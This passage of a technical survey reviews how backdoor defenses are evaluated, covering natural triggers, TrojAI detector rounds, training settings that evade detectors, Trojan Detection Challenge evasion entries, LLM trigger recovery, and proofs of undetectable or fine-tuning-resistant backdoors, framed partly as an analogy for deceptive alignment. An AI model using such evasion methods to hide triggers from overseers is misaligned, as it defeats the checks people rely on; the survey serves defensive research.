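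Other triggers are not hard to find. Chen and colleagues built a second search tool that restarts when it stops making progress and avoids words it has already used. In one flaw-detection task, 93% of the words in its triggers were distinct, compared with 21% for the original search, and the triggers were about equally strong. An ASR of 1% or 2% on known triggers is therefore poor evidence that unlearning has removed the ones nobody found. Tao and colleagues tested hardening more strictly by generating new triggers for the hardened model, and their patches still worked on 27% of images.

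### Clean models that fooled TrojAI's detectors

TrojAI's evaluators planned to measure whether detectors that are good at finding planted backdoors are also good at finding natural ones. They had many teams' detectors and thousands of models but left this measurement to future work. They completed three preliminary studies.

The evaluators began with models that had no planted backdoor but that at least half of the teams had classified as backdoored. Between 4% and 14% of the clean models met this description in nine of the program's first twelve rounds, and 1% to 3% did in the other three. The total over all twelve rounds was 126 of 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The evaluators treated these models as candidates for natural vulnerabilities because several detectors with different designs had misclassified them.

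The researchers compared the candidates with thousands of random groups of clean models to find out what the candidates had in common. In several rounds, the candidates had undergone stronger adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. In one round, half of the candidates had been trained on the same one of eleven datasets, a collection of grocery reviews. Neither pattern held in every round, and many models with the same characteristics caused no trouble.

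The link with adversarial training is a reason to doubt that these candidates were unusually vulnerable. In Tao and colleagues' tests on image classifiers, adversarial training gave some protection against natural backdoors but lowered accuracy. If it has the same effect on TrojAI's models, the candidates may have had fewer natural backdoors than the other clean models, and the detectors may have flagged them only because their weights or responses were atypical. The evaluators did not check whether any of the candidates had a working trigger.

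### Optimized patches on road signs

In the second study, the evaluators looked for triggers directly. They used the models from TrojAI's eleventh round, which classify road signs, and optimized patches to make each model give the same wrong answer for many images of one sign. They did this for both clean and poisoned models, with three sizes of patch, placed either on the sign or in the background. The smallest patches on the sign covered 5% to 15% of it, as the planted triggers did. The evaluators also included the simulated rain and fog used in the models' training, so that a patch could not rely on perfect conditions.

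For most kinds of patch, clean and poisoned models were about equally easy to fool. The exception was small patches on signs, some of which worked more than 80% of the time on poisoned models. Many of these strong patches reproduced the planted trigger. Among those that targeted a sign for which the model had a planted trigger, 73% led to the same wrong label as that trigger, and most looked like it too.

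After the evaluators excluded patches that shared a label with a planted trigger, clean and poisoned models again gave similar results. No small patch on a sign worked more than 80% of the time, while TrojAI's planted triggers worked nearly 100% of the time. Small patches that showed random noise or an unfamiliar sign almost always worked less than 10% of the time, so the pattern on the patch mattered, and covering part of the sign was usually not enough.

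The evaluators concluded that natural vulnerabilities exist but are less severe than planted backdoors, and that they did not appear to distort the program's scores. The result supports this for the round they tested, but that round was unusually favorable. It had only 1 clean model out of 108 that at least half of the teams misjudged, so there was hardly any distortion to explain. The fifth round, with 36 such models out of 252, would have been a better test, although it used text, which would have required a different kind of trigger.

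The gap between 80% and 100% is also partly because evaluators prefer to plant reliable triggers, while nobody selects natural ones for reliability before a search begins. TrojAI also tested detectors on planted backdoors with lower attack success rates, closer to those of natural backdoors.

### A score for natural vulnerability

The third study proposed a way to measure how vulnerable a clean model is. Suppose a model classifies satellite images by the kind of facility they show, and $Z$ is some other property of the image, such as the time of day. For facilities of one class $y$, the effect of changing $Z$ from $z'$ to $z$ is the difference in the model's error rate:

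$$\mathrm{ACE}=P(\text{error}\mid Z=z,\,Y=y)-P(\text{error}\mid Z=z',\,Y=y).$$

The formula for the average causal effect (ACE) measures a causal effect only if the properties are independent of the class and of one another. Otherwise, morning images might have more errors just because they come from a region with unusual buildings.

With few images, a difference in error rates could easily be chance. The evaluators therefore divided the observed difference by its expected random variation:

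$$S=\frac{p-p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the error rates in the two groups of images, $n$ and $n'$ are the sizes of the groups, and $p^*$ is the error rate of both groups combined. A model's overall score is the largest value of $S$ over all the properties, changes and classes tested.

The evaluators tried this on a model trained on more than a million satellite images. Its error rate on military facilities was different between 8:00 and 9:00 than at other times, and the score for this difference was 14.3 in absolute value. They had picked the most extreme of 288 time windows, which inflates the score, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a value that large.

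A high score means the difference in error rates is almost certainly real, but it may still be too small to exploit, because $S$ also grows with the number of images. If the error rates are 30% and 20%, $S$ is about 1.6 with 100 images in each group and about 16 with 10,000. Time of day is also an awkward trigger, since an attacker can't stamp it onto an image and it doesn't lead to any particular wrong answer.

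The evaluators described, but did not carry out, an analysis that would calculate this score for many clean models and check whether detectors flag the high-scoring ones more often. Even a strong result would have shown only that natural weaknesses cause false alarms. Testing whether the detectors that do well on planted backdoors also do well on natural ones would require running many detectors on both kinds. A related TrojAI study of language models doesn't help, because it examined how planted backdoors change a model's internal activity and included no natural ones.

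### An error or a discovery?

Tao and colleagues call natural and planted backdoors "equally dangerous" because attackers can exploit both. TrojAI's evaluators concluded that planted triggers are in effect a different class of attack because they work much more reliably than natural ones. The two groups' conclusions differ more than their measurements do, since both found patches that fool models nobody had tampered with.

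The papers disagree mainly about how strong natural triggers are, which depends on the model and the task. TrojAI's 80% ceiling applies to small patches on road signs, in models that had some adversarial training. The patch for the PyTorch classifier worked on 94% of images while covering less than 1% of the picture. Many triggers for code models barely worked. So "equally dangerous" is a fair description of the strongest natural backdoors, but not of the typical one in code models.

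How dangerous a backdoor is also depends on what an attacker needs to exploit it. An attacker can exploit a natural backdoor just by finding it, without tampering with the data, training or weights as they would to plant one. Tao and colleagues trained three models on different random samples of the same data. Patches they found on one model, when applied to the others, worked on 81% to 96% of images, so an attacker may not need access to the target model.

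When a detector flags a clean model, the flag counts as an error if the model's owner wants to know whether someone tampered with it. But if the owner wants to know whether a stranger could control the model's answers, the flag counts as a discovery, provided that the detector has found a trigger that works.

Suppose a detector examines 200 models, half of them with planted backdoors. It flags 90 of the planted half and 10 of the clean half, and finds a working natural trigger in 6 of those 10. It detects tampering with 90% sensitivity and 10 false alarms, though only 4 of its flags are unconfirmed if the goal is to find exploitable triggers. But if every model has a natural backdoor, as in Tao and colleagues' sample, all 200 are exploitable. The detector has confirmed a trigger in 96 of them, so its sensitivity is 48%.

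Benchmarks with planted backdoors count every flag on a clean model as an error, which rewards developers for making their detectors ignore natural triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a search for triggers must exclude words naturally associated with the target response. *Pick your Poison* (2023) lists among Neural Cleanse's problems that it constructed a nearly perfect trigger for a class nobody had poisoned. Both positions are reasonable if the aim is to catch tampering. But they weaken the claim that improvement on planted backdoors predicts improvement on natural ones, because a detector can score better on the former by becoming worse at finding the latter.

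Researchers also have not settled which weaknesses count as natural backdoors. Chen and colleagues distinguish them from universal adversarial perturbations, which are changes that an attacker computes to fool a model on many inputs at once. They argue that a natural trigger comes from a biased association in the training data. One code-search trigger became considerably weaker without the word "filename", which was unusually common in code matching that trigger's target. But when the most biased words were used as triggers without a search for effective ones, they did only slightly better than random words. The training data seem to supply some of what makes a trigger work, with the search needed to combine it into an effective trigger.

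Some triggers may also be legitimate evidence. Chen and colleagues give the example of `strcpy`, a function that often causes memory errors, so it is reasonable for a model that detects security flaws to react to it. They would count such a feature as a problem only if the model relied on it far too heavily. One image trigger, which pasted half of another picture over the original, changed the answer almost every time, and Tao and colleagues did not find this surprising. A person might also be unsure of the right label, so a defense that leaves this kind of trigger in place has not clearly failed.

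## Experiments that change how the backdoor is planted

Natural backdoors are hard to collect, but researchers can easily vary planted ones. They can change the trigger, poison less of the data, train for longer or use a different network, and then test whether a defense still works. If the defense scores much worse when the planting method changes, it is unlikely to work on natural backdoors. A stable score is weaker evidence that it will, because the defense may rely on a trace that every planting method leaves.

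### Fifteen defenses on three sets of images

Abad and colleagues first counted the datasets and attacks used in the 183 papers they reviewed. Over 73% of the defenses were tested against backdoors in models trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes). Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers tested between one and five attacks, and the newest of the five most popular attacks dates from 2021.

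By the survey's own count, about 58% of the papers considered an attacker who knows the defense. This conflicts with its claim that researchers almost never test a defense against such an attacker. The count is more reliable than the claim, although it doesn't measure how hard those attackers tried.

Abad and colleagues then ran 15 of the defenses in more than 3,000 experiments, with five attacks and four network designs. They used the image datasets MNIST, ImageNet-1K and CIFAR-100, which has small photographs in 100 classes. The best defense on one dataset was sometimes useless on another.

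- PDB, which trains a harmless backdoor of the defender's own into the model to override the attacker's, did best on MNIST. It brought the ASR below 10% and kept about 99% accuracy. On ImageNet-1K it did not finish within ten hours.
- NAD, which fine-tunes a finished model with a second network as its teacher, did best on CIFAR-100, with an ASR of about 25%. On ImageNet-1K it ruined the model's accuracy.
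- Metasift, which picks out training images that are probably clean, was the only defense that worked on ImageNet-1K. It cut the ASR to 1% or less and kept 66% to 80% accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it left the model with only about 12% accuracy.

A tester who screened defenses on CIFAR-100 would therefore have rejected the only one that worked on the largest dataset. Metasift also needs the training data, so someone who downloads a finished model can't use it. None of the defenses designed for finished models did well across the attacks on ImageNet-1K.

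How well the defenses worked also depended on the type of attack. On CIFAR-100, PDB and NAD cut the ASR to 1% or less for simple triggers such as patches, but they did much worse against Narcissus, an attack that poisons images without changing their labels. A benchmark of only patch attacks would have shown almost complete removal. Defenses that succeeded on hard attacks could also fail on easy ones. One clustering defense left an ASR of 93.8% against BadNets, which uses simple patches.

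To measure how much a defense's results depend on the dataset, Abad and colleagues calculated

$$\text{MADS}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i\in D}\left|\text{ASR}_i-\mu\right|,$$

where $D$ is the set of datasets and $\mu$ is the defense's mean ASR over them, and averaged the result over all experiments. A defense with ASRs of 10%, 10% and 70% has a mean of 30% and a MADS of about 27 points. Three defenses scored close to zero, which looks like robustness. But two of them had destroyed the model's accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and the third was PDB, which failed there. A low ASR is easy to keep constant if the model no longer works.

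Some of these differences may be due to settings or chance. Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, which they think probably made several defenses look worse than they are. But an owner who doesn't know the trigger can't tune a defense to reduce the ASR, so default settings are a reasonable guide to practice. When Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half of the defenses. Small differences in rank therefore mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain a defense going from best to unusable.

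### Training the backdoor harder or more gently

The attacker's training settings can matter as much as the dataset. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025) planted the same backdoors at three intensities, mainly in RoBERTa, a language model they trained to classify text. The tasks were recognizing hate speech and judging film reviews. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure.

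In moderate training, the default, they poisoned 3% of the examples and stopped as soon as the backdoor worked 70% of the time. In conservative training, they poisoned 0.5%, halved the learning rate (the size of each weight update), and stopped at the same 70% threshold. In aggressive training, they poisoned 3%, used five times the default learning rate, and went through the data 200 times. Clean accuracy was almost the same in all three cases.

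They tested three detectors. DBS and PICCOLO use trigger inversion. The third, a weight classifier, was trained on 100 other models, half of them backdoored with typical settings. The table shows the share of backdoored models that each detector caught, averaged over the three triggers.

| Task and detector | Moderate | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, DBS | 90% | 57% | 43% |
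| Hate speech, PICCOLO | 62% | 40% | 53% |
| Hate speech, weight classifier | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| Film reviews, DBS | 60% | 37% | 24% |
| Film reviews, PICCOLO | 2% | 0% | 31% |
| Film reviews, weight classifier | 50% | 73% | 33% |

For hate speech, aggressive training reversed the detectors' ranking. The weight classifier went from catching every backdoored model to catching none, while PICCOLO went from last to first. So a clean result from the weight classifier would be strong evidence against a moderately trained backdoor but no evidence against an aggressively trained one.

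Conservative and aggressive training each made detection harder in 12 of 18 combinations of task, trigger and detector. In one exception, the weight classifier did better on conservatively trained film-review models than on the default ones. But the overall pattern also appeared in a larger version of RoBERTa and in Llama 3.2, a newer language model, where the weight classifier caught 77% of moderate backdoors, 17% of conservative ones and 7% of aggressive ones.

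Yan and colleagues explain the failures by how each detector works. Trigger inversion adjusts a guess step by step to lower the loss. After conservative training, the search can still move toward the trigger, but the loss there is about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector may reach the trigger and fail to flag it. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger works, so similar inputs give the search almost no direction. The weight classifier fails because aggressive training moves the weights much further than usual, and their statistics no longer resemble those of the backdoored models it was trained on.

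The aggressively trained backdoors were also the most reliable, with an ASR of 100% in five of the six combinations of task and trigger, so a strong backdoor is not always easy to detect. Yan and colleagues chose the settings with evasion in mind, but unlike builders of deliberately evasive backdoors, they did not train the models against a detector. Someone could produce the same kind of backdoor by accident if they trained for too long.

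### Backdoors that work less often

TrojAI's evaluators tested the opposite case, backdoors too unreliable to include in the official benchmark. Reese and colleagues report two such comparisons, both using models that NIST trained but left out of the benchmark.

The first experiment used models that answer questions about a passage of text. The official test included a backdoored model only if its answers to triggered questions matched the attacker's target with an F1 score above 0.75 (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1). Most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The evaluators tested these weak backdoors with every detector that teams had submitted by March 2024. The median ROC-AUC loss was less than 0.05, and the detectors with the best official scores did not lose noticeably more than the others.

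The second comparison used large language models from the round that required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. The evaluators found 12 models that were good at ordinary tasks but whose triggers all fell below that threshold. Four teams' detectors had perfect ROC-AUCs of 1.0 on the official test. On the 12 weaker models, their scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5, the score expected from guessing. With only 12 backdoored models, the ROC-AUC of a detector that guesses would have a standard error of at least 0.08, so the exact scores are uncertain, but chance can't plausibly explain a fall from 1.0 to about 0.5.

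ASR may not be the real cause of that fall. In a separate analysis, the evaluators studied 40 models trained for the same round, using linear probes. A probe is a simple test of a model's internal activity. Let $\mu_1$ be the average activity when the backdoor is active, and $\mu_0$ the average when it isn't. The probe scores a new input with activity $h$ by

$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)\cdot h,$$

which is higher when the activity resembles that of an active backdoor.

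The evaluators planted some of these backdoors with training texts in which the target response came immediately after the trigger, and others with texts in which it could come anywhere later. The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 in the first group and 0.865 in the second. The response's placement had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the probe's success, while the learning rate, the amount of poisoned data and the number of passes through it had almost none. That doesn't contradict Yan and colleagues, whose aggressive training used 200 passes, compared with at most 16 here.

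Part of the gap may come from when the evaluators measured the model's activity. They cut each text off right after the trigger and read the activity there. A model that has learned to give the target response next must already be preparing it at that point, but a model that has learned to give it later may not be. They also counted the backdoor as active only if the response appeared within 50 tokens, which could mislabel some cases where the response comes later.

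ASR also had a high overall correlation, about 0.8, but the correlation was only 0.48 among backdoors with an immediate response and −0.20 among the others. Most of the apparent effect of ASR therefore came from the position of the response in the training text. Position could also explain the detector failures on the 12 weaker models, if most of those models had learned to give the response later. The evaluators did not separate the effect of position from that of ASR.

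The probes show that the backdoor leaves a clear internal signal, and that how clear the signal is can depend on a detail of planting that most benchmarks would not report. The owner of a downloaded model could not use these probes as a defense, because the evaluators trained them on inputs with the known trigger.

### Sixteen backdoors in one network

Models often differ in more than one way, so comparisons between them can mix up several causes. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) avoided much of this problem by using a single image network with 16 planted backdoors. Entrants had to produce pictures or captions that would help people recognize the triggers. The network and 12 of its triggers came from *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023).

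Four of those 12 triggers were patches, such as a smiley face. Four were styles, such as a wood-grain texture applied to the whole image. The other four were everyday objects. The network had four more triggers, also everyday objects, which the organizers kept secret.

For each of the 12 known triggers, 100 people looked at an entry's output and picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Reese and colleagues give the full results for one entry, FEUD, which searches for a patch that makes the model output the target label, describes the patch in words, and then uses an image generator to make it more recognizable. The recognition rates below are averages over the four triggers of each type.

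| Trigger type | ASR | Recognized with FEUD |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92–98% | 59% |
| Style | 82–100% | 12.5% |
| Everyday object | 31–43% | 63% |

People using FEUD's output recognized styles no more often than they would have by guessing, although style backdoors were among the most reliable in the network. They did best on everyday objects, whose backdoors worked less than half the time overall. Reliability also varied widely within each type. The fork backdoor worked 85% of the time and the apple backdoor 3%. Patches meant to work on any image succeeded 87% of the time on average, compared with 31% for patches meant to work on only one class of image.

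FEUD's designers had mainly patches in mind, but other methods struggled with styles too. Across the earlier study and the competition, at least one method helped people find each patch and each object, but the styles remained hard to find. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be bad at representing styles, or that people may be bad at recognizing them. The test can't separate these explanations because it measures the tool and the person together.

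The secret backdoors were weaker still, with ASRs between 18% and 40%, yet two of the five entries identified all four triggers. Four of the five found the weakest trigger, a chair. This is encouraging for finding natural backdoors, which also tend to be less reliable than planted ones. But entrants knew which wrong label each secret trigger caused, and at least one successful method compared the network with a clean version of it. Someone looking for a natural backdoor would usually have neither the label nor a clean version.

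Style triggers are hard for some defenses but not others. In TrojAI's September 2022 round of image classifiers, detectors did more than 20% worse on backdoored models that had no photo-filter trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that changes to the whole image were easier to detect than small local ones. A whole-image trigger can therefore be easy to detect but hard to reconstruct, so a benchmark cannot rank every backdoor on a single scale of difficulty.

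Casper and colleagues call testing with planted backdoors a "basic sanity check", in effect a way to screen out weak methods. Patch and object triggers suit this purpose, since a method that can't find any of them is probably not worth trying on harder problems. Style triggers would make a poor screen, because they would have eliminated methods that could identify a chair trigger in a backdoor with an attack success rate of only 18%.

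### Detectors on another round's models

TrojAI's evaluators also checked whether teams had overfitted their detectors to the round they were competing in. They took detectors from three early image classification rounds (August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021) and ran each one on the models from the other two rounds.

Detectors that did well in one round often did not do well in others. A detector from the University of California, San Diego did well in the December round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. A team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers had several December detectors that also worked on the August models, but none that worked well on the February ones. The team's February detectors were more general, and some did well on the August models and reasonably well on the December ones.

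These comparisons used cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The penalty for giving a clean model a 99.9% chance of having a backdoor is 6.9, compared with 2.3 for giving it a 90% chance. A detector may therefore score badly on a new round because it is overconfident, even if it still ranks most backdoored models above clean ones. Teams knew this and sometimes improved their scores by adjusting their probabilities. In one case the cross-entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.26 while the ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. The poor scores on new rounds are good evidence that the detectors' probabilities did not carry over to those rounds, but weaker evidence that the detectors could no longer distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

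In the February round, several detectors did much better on the models that teams had received for training than on the hidden test models, which is a sign of overfitting. But they did not score noticeably better on the test models than on a second hidden set, so teams had probably not learned the test set through repeated submissions.

### Would more varied planting help?

Yan and colleagues suggest adding aggressively trained models to the weight classifier's training set. More generally, benchmark designers could vary everything they can think of, so that no defense succeeds by learning one recipe. Some evidence suggests this works for the features they vary. In TrojAI's February 2021 round, the choice of network design changed detection accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average, probably because teams had trained and tuned their detectors on models with the same range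 of designs.

Testing on more varied models can also expose a defense's weaknesses. TrojAI's August 2022 round used object detectors, which locate things in an image, with only two network designs and one dataset. A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) had 15 backdoor detectors that met the evaluators' standard, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.92. The February 2023 round had more designs and datasets, and the team's best three backdoor detectors averaged 0.72. The score of the team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers fell much less, from 0.95 to 0.90. Reese and colleagues note that the narrower August round had favored backdoor detectors trained on examples of other models. Judged on the August results alone, the two teams' methods would have seemed almost equally good.

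BAIT, a backdoor detector for large language models, handled a change of test without any adjustment. It looks for the attacker's target response instead of the trigger, by trying each possible first token and checking whether the model continues with a fixed text unusually confidently. BAIT was built for one version of a TrojAI round and got a perfect score on its first attempt at the revised version. That is better evidence of generality than a high score after tuning, but the result doesn't cover the weaker backdoors on which some of the round's top detectors failed.

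No benchmark can test every combination of settings. For the February 2021 round, the evaluators calculated that the settings they could control allowed about 900 million different models, but they had only about 300 to analyze. Patterns found in such small samples did not always hold in other rounds. Backdoored models with lower accuracy were harder to detect in February 2021, but those with higher accuracy were harder to detect in September 2022.

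A leave-one-family-out test would check directly whether a defense can handle an unfamiliar kind of planted backdoor. The evaluator divides the planted backdoors into families, such as patches, styles, everyday objects and aggressively trained backdoors. The developer trains and tunes the defense on all but one family, and the evaluator tests it on the one left out. They repeat this for each family. If the defense is a removal method that learns nothing from other models, the developer must still choose its settings without seeing results on the left-out family.

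On hate speech, the weight classifier caught 100% of moderate backdoors, 82% of conservative ones and 0% of aggressive ones, an average of 61%. Adding aggressive examples to its training set might bring the last figure close to 100%. The average would then be high, but it would not predict how well the classifier detects backdoors trained in a fourth way. Leaving each family out of the training set in turn would show whether the classifier can detect a kind of backdoor that its developer did not prepare for, as it would have to do with a natural one.

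TrojAI's comparisons between rounds come closest to such a test, but the rounds differed in many ways at once, so it's unclear which change caused a failure. A proper test would change one feature at a time and report the result for the worst family as well as the average. A test with five families would still provide only five observations about unfamiliar backdoors, however many models each family contained.

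Even a defense that passed might depend on something common to every planted family. For example, the training method NONE relied partly on finding poisoned images, which natural backdoors don't have. Evaluators could check for this by including a family of natural backdoors, using triggers found by searching untampered models. The developer would never train or tune the defense on that family, so its score there would directly measure how well it works against natural backdoors.

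## Backdoors built to defeat the defense

Testing a defense on a family of backdoors that its developer never saw shows how well it generalizes. An adversary is a harder test because they look for the backdoors that the defense handles worst.

A benchmark score is an average over planted backdoors, so it is a poor guide to how a defense fares against a backdoor chosen to defeat it, and it can even rank the wrong defense first. Suppose scanner A detects 99% of four kinds of backdoor and 4% of a fifth, while scanner B detects 70% of all five. The benchmark ranks A first, with an average of 80% to B's 70%. But an attacker who has read the results will use the fifth kind, of which A detects 4% and B detects 70%. Planting more backdoors of the same five kinds would make both averages more precise, but A would still rank first.

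### The Trojan Detection Challenge

*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 competition in which attackers and defenders could respond to each other. In the evasion track, entrants had to build backdoored networks that existing detectors would miss. The networks classified handwritten digits, and each backdoor had to work more than 97% of the time. The organizers ran three detectors on each entry and recorded the highest ROC-AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

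| Backdoored networks | Highest ROC-AUC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoors | 0.941 |
| The organizers' own evasive backdoors | 0.739 |
| The three best entries | 0.493 to 0.542 |

The detectors went from very good to useless, although the backdoors still worked almost every time.

The scoring was flawed because entrants gained by pushing the ROC-AUC of two detectors, both fixed rules, below 0.5. A detector with an ROC-AUC of 0.2 is informative, because reversing its predictions gives 0.8. Mazeika and colleagues report that the winning entries were still more evasive than the organizers' own backdoors after allowing for this. The third detector, MNTD, fell to chance even though the organizers had trained it on the submitted networks.

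A separate detection track used 3,000 networks, half of them backdoored, trained on four image datasets. Established detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.74, and the best entry scored 0.9998. The organizers had made these backdoors harder to detect too, and the two tracks used different networks and detectors. The effect of evasion is therefore better measured by the comparison within the evasion track than by the difference between the two tracks' scores.

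For the final round, the organizers made 1,000 new digit networks, half of them backdoored with one of the three best evasion methods, and invited teams to detect which ones were backdoored. Established detectors scored between 0.49 and 0.60. Two new detectors scored 1.00 and a third scored 0.997. Di Tang, who had also won the evasion track, achieved one of the 1.00 scores.

Attackers beat detectors they could study, and defenders then beat backdoors they could study, so whichever side moved last won. At least one of the perfect detectors was a classifier trained on network weights, so it probably learned from labeled examples of the same evasion method. The owner of a downloaded model has no such examples. But the attacker can't change a copy the owner has already downloaded, so the owner can scan it again whenever better tools appear.

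### Backdoors in language models

*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a language-model benchmark from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers several kinds of attack, including one backdoor designed to evade detection. Some techniques could detect that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably found the backdoor itself.

In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report some of the benchmark's results for six models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They make the generous assumption that the defender knows what the attacker wants the model to do, such as comply with harmful requests. The defender also has the model's weights, but not its training data.

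Two methods that search for prompts producing the unwanted behavior recovered none of the planted triggers. They instead found jailbreaks, other strings that make the model comply. A third method, which estimates how strongly each token disturbs the weights involved in refusing, recovered 42% of the triggers. Hughes and colleagues also tried about 12,000 tokens one at a time. In most models, the planted trigger was among the most effective tokens, but so were many others. In one model, it ranked near the middle.

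Those figures come from simple triggers, such as a short word added to the prompt. They are good evidence that current methods can't be trusted to find a trigger. But we can learn little from them about how much harder evasion makes the task, because a method that recovers 0% of simple triggers can't do any worse on evasive ones.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Their scanner reconstructs triggers from two traces that planting a backdoor leaves in a language model. The model tends to memorize its poisoned training examples, which the scanner can extract, and it shows distinctive internal patterns when the trigger is present. The scanner may work well against attackers who take no precautions. But a natural backdoor has no poisoned examples to memorize, and an attacker who knows about the scanner will try to avoid leaving either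 trace.

### Why no detector works against everything

Competitions can't settle whether some future detector would catch every backdoor. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) studied this question mathematically in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. In their setup, a coin toss decides whether a training set of $N$ examples is clean or contains some altered examples. The detector receives a model trained on that set, along with some extra clean data, and has to determine whether the set was clean. Random guessing is wrong half the time.

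They call a detector universal if its error rate stays below a limit $\alpha$ for every possible kind of clean data and every backdoor that changes the data enough. To find out whether one can exist, they make the task easier by giving the detector the whole training set and exact knowledge of what clean data look like. If a detector fails with this much help, one that sees only the model will fail too.

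Even the better-informed detector needs a training set of at least roughly

$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\ln\frac{1}{2\alpha}},$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible examples and $\beta$ is the largest overlap allowed between clean and altered data. (This is their bound simplified for large $|\mathcal{X}|$.) A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are $256^{3072}$ possible photographs. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\beta=0.001$, the training set would need at least $10^{3697}$ of them. The real one has 50,000. For a small table of flower measurements, the same bound is only a few dozen examples. If the number of possible examples is infinite, every detector faces some case in which it does no better than guessing.

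The theorem rules out only a universal detector, which would have to work on every conceivable kind of clean data. The data that defeats a particular detector may look nothing like photographs, so the theorem doesn't show that backdoors in real image classifiers are undetectable. Pichler and colleagues accept that detection can work in specific settings, but they conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the data or the attacker. A benchmark can show only that a detector works where its assumptions hold, however many planted backdoors it includes.

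### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes another limit, which comes from having too little computing power rather than too little data, as in Pichler and colleagues' work. In its example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few details. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two main results about what the bank can discover.

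One result covers any classifier, but assumes that the bank can only submit inputs and read the answers. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Such signatures exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes that these functions exist. The backdoored model gives different answers from the original only on inputs that carry a valid signature. Without the key, the bank can't find such an input in any realistic amount of time, even if it reads the model's code. The code could still reveal the signature check, which this construction doesn't hide.

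The other result holds even if the bank can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data. The company follows the agreed training method and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for two narrow classes of model:

- Random Fourier feature models have one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, as much of post-quantum cryptography does.
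- Random ReLU networks have one hidden layer of a simpler and more common kind of unit. The proof assumes that it is hard to find a densely connected group hidden in a large random network of points, which is known as the planted clique problem.

Neither class includes the deep networks that people download today, in which training changes every layer. Whether these fully hidden backdoors could survive such training is an open question. The backdoors are also easy to copy, since someone who learns how the company altered one application can alter others the same way.

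Within the two classes, though, every efficient detector has a ROC-AUC of about 0.5 on these backdoors, whatever it scored on planted ones. Even a perfect benchmark score is therefore no evidence that such a backdoor is absent.

Fine-tuning can't guarantee that a backdoor is removed either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that an attacker can convert any network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method. The owner would probably notice that training had no effect, but the backdoor would remain.

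### What an attacker can do with poisoned data alone

The attacker in these proofs supplies the finished model. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to the training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for attacks that work through the labels of those examples. If ordinary training can teach a model to recognize triggers from labeled examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn to recognize them the same way. So the attacker can't teach the model a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

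Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one test, the trigger was a list of 16 numbers in which the number at a secret position was large. The backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders who trained on labeled examples reached 85% to 93%. When the secret rule mixed all 16 numbers in a way that is hard to learn, the backdoored models and the defenders both stayed at about 50%.

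The proof assumes the defender has labeled examples of triggered inputs, which the owner of a downloaded model lacks. In another experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion to get such examples. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to appear together. Defenders could usually reconstruct the rule for up to eight strings, but most attempts failed at ten. The search also used the attacker's target response, which an owner may not know.

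A dishonest supplier might be able to protect a backdoor cryptographically, but a stranger who posts poisoned text on the web can't. A benchmark in which every backdoor comes from mislabeled training data leaves out the attackers who could use this protection.

### Checking one input at a time

An owner may not need to know whether a model has a backdoor, as long as something catches the trigger when it arrives. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* calls this dynamic detection, as opposed to static detection, which examines the model without any particular input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied when dynamic detection is possible, using a game with four steps:

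1. The attacker chooses an original model and the distribution that inputs come from.
2. A random draw from that distribution decides which input will be the trigger.
3. The attacker makes a backdoored model that gives a different answer on the trigger, but disagrees with the original on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the backdoored model with its trigger, and has to say which.

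A defender with unlimited computing power can label several random samples of inputs with the suspect model's answers, train a new model on each sample, and take a vote of the new models on the input in question. If the vote differs from the suspect model's answer, the defender raises an alarm.

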